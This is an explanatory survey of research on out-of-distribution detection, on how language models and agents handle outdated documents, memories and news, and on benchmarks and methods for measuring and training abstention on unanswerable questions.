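Benchmarks differ on which inputs a detector should reject. *MM++* counts ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of photographs from the same 1,000 classes, as out-of-distribution (OOD). OpenOOD counts them as familiar images in slightly new conditions, which a system ought to answer. Flagging these photographs therefore raises a detector's score in the first evaluation and lowers it in the second. NINCO is also far-OOD in *MM++* but near-OOD in OpenOOD. A hospital has to decide for itself whether its system should reject or handle images from a new scanner, and a published AUROC may be based on the opposite decision.

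Changed conditions also make the threshold unreliable, because the 95% acceptance rate holds only for images taken under the same conditions as the test images. If a new scanner slightly changed the contrast of every image, the detector might accept only 80% of ordinary images. False alarms in the base-rate example would then rise from 495 to 1,980, even though no new class had appeared. When OpenOOD added corrupted, restyled and resampled versions of familiar images to the test, all current approaches had serious difficulty.

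Benchmarks also fix the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The ImageNet test in OpenOOD contains 45,000 familiar images, and one of its near-OOD sets contains 49,000 unfamiliar ones. These proportions are suitable for comparing detectors, but they don't reflect how often a clinic or a vehicle encounters unfamiliar inputs, which determines whether the false alarms are tolerable. Detectors also score each image separately in these tests, so the results don't cover detectors that monitor a stream of inputs for gradual change.

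## Experiments on language models and agents given outdated evidence

An image detector checks whether an input resembles the training data, so an expired fact about a familiar subject would pass. In language models, expired facts come from training and from the documents, tool results and stored memories that a system adds to the prompt. Researchers have tested both sources by giving models old evidence, changing one thing at a time, and counting how many answers change.

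### What a training cutoff says

A language model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its developer collected no more training text. The model can't have learned about later events, and it doesn't necessarily know about everything before the cutoff. The date itself can be uncertain. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), some models claim a cutoff that is too early while also making up details about events far beyond their training period. Several have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because training happens in stages.

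In 2024, J. Cheng, Marone and colleagues proposed a way to estimate a model's effective cutoff from the outside. They measure how well the model predicts versions of the same texts from different months, and take the month it predicts best. The result is sometimes earlier than the date the developer reports. But a single date may not describe a model well, because its knowledge of different facts can stop at different times. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo2 models, which have a cutoff of about 2023, on 18 recurring facts. Some answers were correct for 2023 and others for earlier years, with no clear pattern pointing to one year.

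A model can also prefer an outdated answer even when it can produce the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tests four open models and counts only facts for which the model could produce the newer answer when the prompt included a cue about time. Without the cue, the models preferred the older answer 4.1% to 10.3% of the time. The rate was lowest for the smallest model, so a lack of capacity alone doesn't explain the problem.

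*Stale-Document Poisoning*, by three researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, compares how accurately language models answer questions about older and newer changes in medical advice. Twelve models answered 88% to 100% of questions correctly when the advice had changed years before their training. When it had changed recently, accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty, because the questions about older and newer changes were not the same.

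### One outdated document against a correct answer

The usual remedy for old training data is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval can make things worse if the documents are also out of date. To measure this, the Danish team collected 317 *knowledge reversals*, cases where official advice or rules have changed, and checked them against official sources that carry dates. There are 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each comes with a question, the current answer, the old answer and a short document supporting each answer. Each document contains little more than a year and a recommended approach.

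The team counts poisoned answers as follows:

1. Ask the question without a document, and keep only the items the model gets right.
2. Ask again with the outdated document in the prompt.
3. Calculate the share of those items on which the model no longer gives the current answer.

The first step excludes mistakes that the model would have made anyway. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 51 medical questions correctly on its own. With an outdated document and an instruction to follow it, the model got 39 of them wrong, a poisoning rate of 76%. An automatic judge classified the answers, and its labels matched the final human labels on 185 of 200 responses.

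In a separate comparison on medical questions, a document with a neutral header giving only its year overturned 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers and 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge raised the rates to 75% and 66%. The instruction made 19 more of each model's answers wrong and corrected none.

The table gives the poisoning rates with the instruction.

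| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5, which is much stronger than these four, answered 83 of the 87 medical questions correctly without a document, but lost 74 of those correct answers when given an outdated one. It did better in other fields, losing 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, although these samples are small.

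The highest rates are hard to interpret as errors of judgment, because a model told to prefer the document over its own knowledge is doing what the user asked when it repeats the old advice. The 30% and 37% rates are better evidence that models trust old documents too readily, because those prompts didn't include that instruction. But they come from two small models and about 50 questions each, so they are a poor guide to how often a current commercial assistant would make the same mistake.

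The same reliance on retrieved documents helps when the documents are current. Given up-to-date documents for all 87 medical questions, each of six open models answered at least 86 correctly. Training models to ignore retrieved documents would therefore remove most of the benefit of retrieval.

Models often failed on questions even after labelling the document superseded or uncertain. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the outdated documents as uncertain. When then told to answer by following the document, Llama failed on 35 of 53 questions whose documents it had labelled superseded, and Qwen failed on 36 of 49 whose documents it had labelled uncertain.

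### The same evidence on two dates

Current and outdated documents recommend different things, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time. The Danish team therefore ran a second test on 50 reversals for which official sources clearly identify when the old advice stopped applying. The model saw the same old document, question and two answer options twice. Only the question's date differed, falling before the advice ended in one version and after it in the other.

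The measure is the *applicability gap*:

gap = share of old answers while the advice is valid − share of old answers after it has ended

The gap would be 1 for a perfect model, which always gives the old answer before the change and never after it, and is 0 for a model that ignores the date. The researchers compared prompts with dates alone, with a sentence stating when the advice stopped applying, and with the same information in a small table.

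| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched correctly on only 6 and 7 of the 50 items when given dates alone, but on 47 to 50 when given a stated end. The small models improved much less, which suggests that the benefit of a stated end depends on the model's ability to use it.

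The dates-only condition tests knowledge as well as reasoning. Without another source, a reader given a document from 2015 and a question from 2025 can't know that the advice was withdrawn in 2021, and even a careful person might keep the old answer. The prompt with a stated end date supplies that fact, so the model only has to compare two dates. The experiment therefore shows that large models can apply a validity window when they are given one, but not that they can work it out from the document and question dates.

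The researchers also examined the two large models' internal states, the long lists of numbers a model computes at each position in the text as it processes a prompt. For up to 20 items on which each model already switched correctly, they copied the state at the question's date from one version of the prompt into the other. This moved the preference between the two answers by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both versions, moved it by 0.04 and 0.03.

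This is strong evidence that the question's date affects the answer on these items, but the size of the effect is less informative than it looks. The swap took place in the first layer, where the state at that position probably contains little besides the date, so it is close to editing the date in the prompt. That edit moved the preference by almost the same amounts, 23.07 and 7.78 logits. More interestingly, the model components that carried the information to the answer also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number was above a threshold. The models seem to treat checking a stated expiry date as a comparison like any other, which may explain why they do it well when the date is written down.

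### Ranking documents by date

A system can also try to keep old documents out of the prompt. The Danish team built a *re-ranker*, which takes the four documents most similar to the question and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains explicit wording about supersession

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose the collection covers 1996 to 2026, and the system has to choose between a 2016 document with a similarity of 0.85 and a 2022 document with a similarity of 0.70. Their recencies are about 0.67 and 0.87, so they score 0.76 and 0.78, and the system chooses the newer one. It would have chosen the older one if that document's similarity were 0.95. If the two dates were swapped by mistake, the system would choose the document that is actually older, by 0.86 to 0.68.

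In the experiment, each question had one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, the re-ranker cut the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but the rates stayed above 50%. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, the changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 1.1, and none were significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four domains, which is worse than ranking by similarity alone.

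A more basic weakness of a rule that prefers newer documents is that old advice can still be valid and a recent document can repeat outdated advice. A document's date is at best a clue to when its advice applies, so the rule works only to the extent that newer documents in the collection replace older ones.

### When an assistant should look again

An assistant that uses tools faces a similar problem within a single conversation. If a user repeats a question three hours later, the assistant should look up a share price again, but not the radius of a planet. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models make this choice as people would.

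The TicToc dataset contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules to intensive-care monitors. GPT-4o wrote the conversations from hand-made examples, and the researchers checked them. In each one, the assistant has already used a tool, and the user's last question depends on the result. Every conversation has three versions with different delays before that question. The delays average three seconds, three minutes and three hours in fast-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months in slow-changing ones.

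At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions, choosing between a direct answer and a new tool call, with two options for those who were unsure. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the annotators were confident. People preferred a direct answer in 1,904 of these and a new tool call in 1,112. The score is:

alignment = ½ × (share of "call again" cases where the model calls a tool + share of "answer directly" cases where it doesn't)

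A model that always calls a tool scores 50%, and so does a model that never calls one. Without timestamps in the messages, 18 models scored close to 50%, and the best scored just above 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when the messages had timestamps, whether or not people wanted a new call.

Stating in the prompt how much time had passed did not help most models and improved a few by 1 to 4 points, so arithmetic was not the main difficulty. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar delays, which suggests that they treat the number of messages as a sign of age. Like the models in the paired test, Qwen3 models rarely used the dates they had, and their written reasoning contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

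A short reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules about when to call a tool substantially improved o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, but did little for most others. Further training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used 50 of the scenarios to train five models of up to 8 billion parameters to prefer the human choice, giving more weight to cases where people agreed strongly. All five improved greatly on the other 26 scenarios, so they had learned something more general than the right answers to the training scenarios.

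The models in this test are at least a year old, so the 65% ceiling may not hold for current ones. TicToc also measures agreement with human intuition, not whether the data had changed. People's sense of how quickly a price or a regulation changes is a rough estimate of its hazard rate, and it can be wrong in unfamiliar domains. A new tool call refreshes the evidence only if the source has something newer. For the man with failing kidneys, another lookup of his record on Thursday would return Monday's blood test.

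### Sending later news to earlier decisions

An assistant that checks everything before deciding still can't see news that comes out afterwards. In the theory of Merimi and colleagues, this execution gap limits how much fresh evidence can help. Their *decision ledger* is a way to get later news to a decision while someone can still revise it. The ledger stores each decision with its alternatives, its evidence, the time of the action and the deadline for revision. It also stores background facts the assistant found while deciding, such as which substation supplies the restaurant's district.

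The ledger works as follows:

1. When the model makes a decision, it writes three to eight *watch conditions*, which describe specific events that would stop the plan from working. They name everything the plan depends on, including alternative names and suppliers further up the chain.
2. When a news item appears, a search program compares it with all open decisions and sends it to the three that match best. This step uses no language model.
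3. At the revision deadline, the model reads the news that arrived for the decision and either keeps its choice or switches.
4. A decision that received no news stands without another model call.

Merimi and colleagues tested this on invented decisions and notices, for which they could calculate the right answer from the stated times. The hardest set has 128 decisions, half of which should change. Some important notices name the chosen option, while others mention only a local nickname for the district or the substation behind it. The table shows how many important notices reached the right decision and how often the final decision was correct.

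| What the search program compares with the news | Important notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no news delivered) | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Name of the option | 25% | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Text of the decision | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Decision text and all background facts | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Decision text and watch conditions | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
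| No search (all news delivered) | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The 50% in the first row follows from the design, because half the decisions should stand and the system keeps them all when it receives no news. The experiment therefore illustrates the limit on fresh evidence but does not test the constant hazard rate that the limit assumes.

The other rows show a tradeoff between missing important news and delivering misleading news. Matching notices against all the background facts delivered every important notice, but also 89 of 96 misleading notices about things that mattered to other decisions. These matched because the background facts mentioned the same things in passing, such as the substation that powers a local tram line. Watch conditions delivered only 20 of the 96. Claude did about equally well with either method. The two weaker models were more easily misled and did best with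 watch conditions, although the advantage over the full background was statistically significant only for Ministral.

Claude wrote the watch conditions for all three models, which may have helped the weaker two. In an easier test, Qwen3-8B wrote its own and got 62.7% of decisions right, compared with 71.8% when the system matched news to the decision by similarity of meaning, though this difference could be due to chance. Watch conditions were also unnecessary when the important news named the option or something mentioned in the evidence. On a set of 75 such decisions, keyword search on the decision text raised accuracy from 36.0% to 97.3% for Claude, 98.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 85.3% for Qwen3-235B.

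### Errors about when a change takes effect

Merimi and colleagues gave the models exactly the notices related to each decision, to separate errors in judgment from errors in delivering the notices. The table shows how often each model kept a decision that should have stood, with 16 decisions in each row.

| Related news | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disruption ends before the activity starts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
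| The disruption starts after the activity ends | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| The news is harmless | 100% | 69% | 50% |
| The disruption affects something the user doesn't need | 100% | 62% | 25% |

The prompt told the models to ignore changes that would not be in effect during the activity, and the notices gave the start and end of each disruption. Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B still abandoned the plan in every case where the disruption ended before the activity began. They seem to react to the announcement of a problem regardless of its dates.

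This also weakens Merimi and colleagues' conclusion that delivering an important notice is enough to make a model change its decision. They found that models switched in at least 90% of cases once such a notice arrived, but a model that abandons its plan after almost any bad news would also score well on that measure. The high switching rate is much better evidence of judgment for Claude, which kept all the plans that should have stood.

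Ordinary code can make the comparison instead. When a filter removed notices about changes that started after the activity had ended, Qwen3-235B's accuracy on the set of 75 decisions rose from 85.3% to 92.0%, although with so few decisions this could be chance. Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely made this mistake, and their accuracy did not change.

### Memories that retire old facts

Assistants that remember earlier conversations accumulate several versions of the same fact. *Time and Space* (2026) distinguishes memories that carry only a timestamp from those that store a validity interval for each fact. Some newer, bitemporal systems also store the transaction time.

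The end of a fact's validity interval usually has to come from the fact that replaces it. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), an old fact's validity ends when its replacement enters the system. This is easy to automate, but the old fact may have stopped being true earlier. If a user moves house in March and mentions it in June, the system will treat the old address as valid until June and give the wrong answer about where the user lived in April.

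The system also has to recognise that two statements describe the same fact. It can't do this reliably by comparing their wording, because "the service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" are more alike than many paraphrases. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, statements that contradicted a stored fact had an average similarity to it of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for statements that repeated it. The paper's system, MemStrata, splits each statement into a subject, a relation and a value. If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system closes the old fact's validity interval and stops retrieving it.

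On four tests about software changes, MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly, while ordinary retrieval answered 20% to 47% correctly. When ordinary retrieval had to give an answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time. The paper comes from the company that makes MemStrata, and each test has only 20 to 30 pairs of facts in a fixed format. The old and new statements contain no dates or words such as "deprecated", so a model that saw both had no fair way to tell which was current. The results show that retiring outdated facts works when the system can identify them cleanly, but they exaggerate MemStrata's advantage over a system that displays dates.

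*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested that alternative and reports results for 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Two language models, or "readers", each received the five statements that a memory retrieved and had to give the current value.

| What the memory does | Accuracy without dates (Qwen2.5-14B / GLM-4.6) | Accuracy with years shown (Qwen2.5-14B / GLM-4.6) |
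|---|---|---|
| Keeps all versions, most similar first | 56% / 61% | 96% / 96% |
| Keeps all versions, moves the newest of the closest matches to the top | 33% / 68% | 96% / 94% |
| Overwrites the old version | 98% / 97% | 98% / 97% |

Showing the year next to each statement worked almost as well as removing the old versions. Without the year, putting the newest version first lowered one reader model's score, because the old version was still beside it. Murshed confirmed this by comparing two memories that, for each question, both returned the same statement first. Without years, Qwen2.5-14B scored 98% with the memory that had removed the old versions and 33% with the memory that had kept them. When the years were shown, it scored 98% with both.

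Validity marks help only if the software uses them. Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use the marks. On a sample of 150 facts, the reader was right 59% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to put valid facts first, accuracy rose to 89%. An older release of Mem0, another system, compared new memories with stored ones, but the newer release that Murshed tested did not. The reader's accuracy was 72% with the older release and 63% with the newer one.

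Recognising that two statements concern the same fact is much harder when people use short names, as they do in conversation. A memory that matched subjects by their exact full name ranked the current fact first for 97% of questions when every statement used that name, but for only 17% when later statements used short forms such as "M. Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Looser name matching, applied both when storing statements and when answering questions, raised the lower figure to 83%. A mistaken match can do lasting damage if the memory deletes the old version, so marking a fact as invalid is safer than overwriting it.

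### Whether a stated window beats a date

Dates barely helped in the Danish team's paired test, but they solved most of the problem in Murshed's. This is probably because Murshed's readers usually saw both the old and the new version, so they only had to pick the later one. The models in the paired test saw only the old document, with nothing in it to show that it had been replaced. A stated end of validity is therefore most valuable when the system has failed to retrieve the replacement, or when no replacement exists yet.

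An explicit validity window can also reduce accuracy if it exposes the model to old values. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compares a memory that lists facts as separate entries with validity dates and one that describes each fact's history in prose. The dated entries led to 72 correct answers out of 81, and the prose led to 79. The paper attributes the gap to the old values among the dated entries. For questions about the present, using the window to filter out expired facts is probably better than showing them to the model and relying on it to compare dates.

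The results from the decision ledger support this for weaker models, which ignored the start and end times written in the notices. Qwen2.5-72B used a stated end time perfectly in the paired test, but that test asked directly whether one piece of evidence applied and offered two answers. In the ledger, models had to work out whether two periods overlapped while deciding what to do about a restaurant or a train. Models that pass a short multiple-choice test about validity may still fail when the check is a small part of a larger task.

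Tests with two options leave out responses a good assistant would often choose, such as looking for a newer source or telling the user the advice may have changed. TicToc includes the choice to check again, but it excludes the 2,576 versions on which people were less certain, where a rule would probably be most useful.

The invented news streams also contain far more important news than real life would. Half the decisions in the hardest set should change, which overstates the benefit of switching. When Qwen3-235B received all the related news, it made every necessary switch but kept only 41% of the plans it should have kept, for an accuracy of 70%. If only 5% of decisions needed to change and the model behaved the same way, its accuracy would be about 44%, compared with 95% for a system that never revised anything. This assumes that every plan has related news. If only one in ten of the sound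 plans did, accuracy would be about 94%, still slightly lower than never revising. The ledger could be worthwhile even then, because switching needlessly to a slightly worse restaurant is less of a problem than walking to a closed one.

Real news is also vague, sometimes false, and often missing the date when a change begins. In all these experiments, an outside source established when information stopped being current. The Danish team took the end date of each recommendation from official sources after the advice had changed, the ledger's notices included their start and end times, and the memory systems relied on a newer fact arriving. No such source exists for when a patient's blood test no longer reflects his kidney function, so that time has to be estimated.

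## Experiments on whether language models decline when they should

A language model may do best to decline or ask for more information if it can't answer a question reliably, for example because nothing in the prompt shows when the evidence stopped applying. Most experiments on this use current, well-worded questions that a careful person would refuse to answer as asked.

### What stands in for an unfamiliar input

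Unlike an image classifier, a language model has no fixed list of classes that an input can fall outside. Outsiders can rarely show that a question is unlike anything in the model's training text, because that text covers much of the public internet and they usually can't search it. Unusual questions also don't always lead to wrong answers. A model can often add two numbers that it has never seen together, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some models may fail when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question is unusual.

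Researchers therefore mostly use questions that have no definite answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts these questions into six groups. In the table, the dog example comes from that paper, and the World Cup, tigers and Georgia examples come from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026).

| Problem with the question | Example |
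|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Who won the 2030 World Cup? |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? |
| Missing context | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg/kg, if nobody gives her weight? |
| Unclear intent | What is the capital of Georgia? |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma on which people disagree |
| Stale | A question whose answer has changed since the model's training |

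These groups are only a partial substitute for unfamiliar inputs. People discuss unsolved problems widely online, so a question about one can be very familiar to a model and still have no known answer.

The scope of a deployment is another substitute, similar to the operational design domain of a vehicle. A hospital's dosing assistant should decline a question about tax, even if the model behind it could answer well. The question about the nine-year-old boy lacks context if the prompt leaves out his age, and is outside the scope of an assistant meant for adults if the prompt includes it.

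### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 prompts, some answerable and some not. For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They count a response as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by stating what is missing. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses, matching human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. The paper also reports *precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which falls when a model declines questions it should answer.

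The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of famous unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size had almost no effect on average, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. On the stale questions, models that answered more correctly tended to abstain less.

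Kirichenko and colleagues also tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to reason at length in writing before they answer. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 with the ordinary models each was built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and the drop also appeared in maths and science, the subjects they had trained on most. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Results for o1 were mixed.

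Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, but a separate comparison supports the same conclusion. Tülu 3's developers published copies of the model from each stage of its training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewards answers a program verifies as correct.

The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Counting those doubts as abstentions raised recall but lowered precision, because the reasoning also contained doubts about questions the models could answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain was simpler and worked better. It raised recall for both kinds of model without a significant loss of precision.

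### Newer models

The best models of 2026 still answer many questions they should decline. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers from some multiple-choice questions and counted how often models chose a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate on every benchmark, from 17% on a reading test to 54% on medical questions with images. The Qwen models in the comparison chose an answer 90% to 100% of the time. A model could score perfectly on this measure by declining everything, so the paper also counted the groups of questions in which a model got every answerable question right and declined all the others. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 30% of groups.

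Reasoning training still seems to reduce abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with the ordinary versions. The ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six pairs, and the reasoning models had shifted clearly towards answering. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 instructions for robots. GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort, and its smaller versions abstained about as often as the full model.

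Across all six models in that test, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there and only 2.6% when it could refer to any of several objects. The second figure may exaggerate the problem, because when someone asks for a cup and there are two identical ones, picking either is usually more helpful than asking.

Language models have trouble detecting false premises even when a prompt asks about them directly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 500 sound questions and 500 with a false premise, all from the same Reddit forum. When asked whether the premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the others 0.84. For four of the models tested, this check separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67, and for Qwen2.5-3B it did worse than guessing. The Qwen models are small and from 2024, so current assistants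 may well do better. The test is also harder than most because both kinds of question came from the same people. In SelfAware, an older benchmark, unanswerable questions are easier to recognise because they differ from answerable ones in topic and vocabulary.

### Whether search makes models answer too much

Xie and colleagues tested whether search, the usual remedy for old training data, also leads models to answer questions they should decline. Their set has 1,188 questions, half unanswerable. They matched the two halves by length and meaning so that a model couldn't use the wording alone to tell them apart. Nine models answered from memory and then with up to ten Wikipedia searches per question.

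| | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine models | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% → 54.2% | 60.8% → 27.5% |
| Average of the other eight | 58.0% → 70.7% | 52.7% → 50.2% |

The paper reports these averages as a relative gain of 24.0% in accuracy and a relative loss of 12.8% in abstention. Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. For the other eight models, search raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points and lowered abstention by only 2.5. The automatic judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time, so the 2.5-point drop is not very reliable.

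The result still shows that search doesn't teach a model when to decline. With search, the nine models declined about 60% of the questions with unknown answers or false premises, but only 22% of those with missing context. For example, if a question doesn't specify whether "Georgia" is the country or the US state, search can find pages about both but can't reveal which one the user meant. Abstention improved when the search results included *negative evidence*, such as a page explaining that nobody knows the answer. For o4-mini, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse as the search limit rose to 19.

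For most uses, a model with search is still the better choice, especially when the facts change. Extra searches are worth limiting, and when a question lacks context, the system should ask the user for it before searching.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that models guess because developers train and select them with tests that reward guessing. They start with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to decline those questions. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work like this.

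They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with c equal to 1 − t. For the hospital that required 95%, the penalty would be 19 points.

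Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. Model A declines the other 30, while Model B guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy only) | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −140 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Accuracy alone ranks B first, although B gives 24 wrong answers and A gives none. The penalty also discourages excessive refusal, because a model gives up points when it declines a question it would probably get right.

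Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proof that guessing maximises an accuracy score is trivial. Whether this explains the behaviour of real models depends on how much developers train for such scores, which the paper doesn't measure. The Tülu results offer some support, since abstention fell after training that rewarded only correct answers. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Tülu had already become worse at abstaining on questions with missing context in an earlier stage, when it was learning from example responses. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples contained too few such questions.

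A penalty also works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model that gives a false premise a score of 0.84 would still answer at a target of 0.75. Kalai and colleagues list other limits. Their scheme treats all errors as equally bad, so a slightly wrong date is penalised as much as a dangerous dose. It also doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt, as with Georgia. And the targets are somewhat arbitrary, because the harm of an error varies between uses. These are good reasons not to expect too much from the change, but accuracy-only scoring has the same faults and also rewards guessing.

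### Agreement between several answers

A system can estimate a model's uncertainty by asking the same question several times. One common measure, *semantic entropy*, works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, usually with another model that checks whether each answer implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy, −Σ q × ln(q), where q is the share of answers in each group.
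4. Decline if the entropy is above a threshold.

Suppose a model answers the question about Georgia ten times. If six answers mean Tbilisi and four mean Atlanta, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten mean Tbilisi, the entropy is zero, even if the wording differs. The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. For example, if an assistant always treats the boy as an adult, its answers would have an entropy of zero.

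Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, tested a simpler version that compares final answers, along with other methods. Their own method looks for answers that come from the model's memory instead of the documents in the prompt:

1. Replace the names of people, places and organisations in the question and documents with invented ones, keeping the relations between them.
2. Ask the altered question, and translate any invented name in the answer back to the original.
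3. Do this with three sets of invented names.
4. Decline unless at least two of the three answers match the original answer.

Suppose the question is who runs a company, and the documents describe only its products. If the company is real, the model may supply a name from its training data. That data can't include the head of a company that doesn't exist, so the model's answers will probably stop matching.

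The table shows results for GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. The model should decline every question in this version of FaithEval and answer almost every question in MIRAGE.

| Method | FaithEval: declined | MIRAGE: declined | MIRAGE: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.1% | 0.6% | 91.3% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 38.7% | 5.8% | 85.9% |
| Agreement between samples | 16.4% | 1.8% | 92.5% |
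| Separate check for sufficient evidence | 70.7% | 49.6% | 44.7% |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% | 93.0% |

Checking agreement between samples did little harm on MIRAGE but caught few of the bad questions, which suggests that GPT-5.1's unsupported answers were mostly consistent across samples. The separate evidence check caught as many as Twin Worlds, but it also declined half the questions in MIRAGE. The prompt encouraging abstention, which follows the approach in AbstentionBench, did more harm here than Kirichenko and colleagues found. On FEVER, a set of claims to check, it raised the abstention rate from 32.1% to 84.3% and cut accuracy from 62.6% to 40.0%.

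Twin Worlds helped much less on FEVER, where it improved accuracy by only 3 points. Because it depends on names, it works better for questions about who did what than for questions about quantities. It also wouldn't detect an outdated document. If a document names last year's chief executive, the model will still follow the document when invented names replace the real ones, so all the answers will match.

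### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train abstention directly, by rewarding a model for answering questions that can be answered and declining those that can't. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to give exactly "I don't know" as its final answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to decline and then clarify the problem. This can make a refusal more useful, because a user who learns what information is missing, such as a dog's weight, can supply it.

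A model trained to decline unanswerable questions may learn only what they sound like. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) examined models that had learned from examples to decline questions about a scene. They had high recall and precision, but they did almost as well with the images shuffled or removed. Simple classifiers given only the text of the question did equally well. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by asking each of 194 questions twice, once with the correct option and once without it, so the wording of the question doesn't reveal whether it can be answered.

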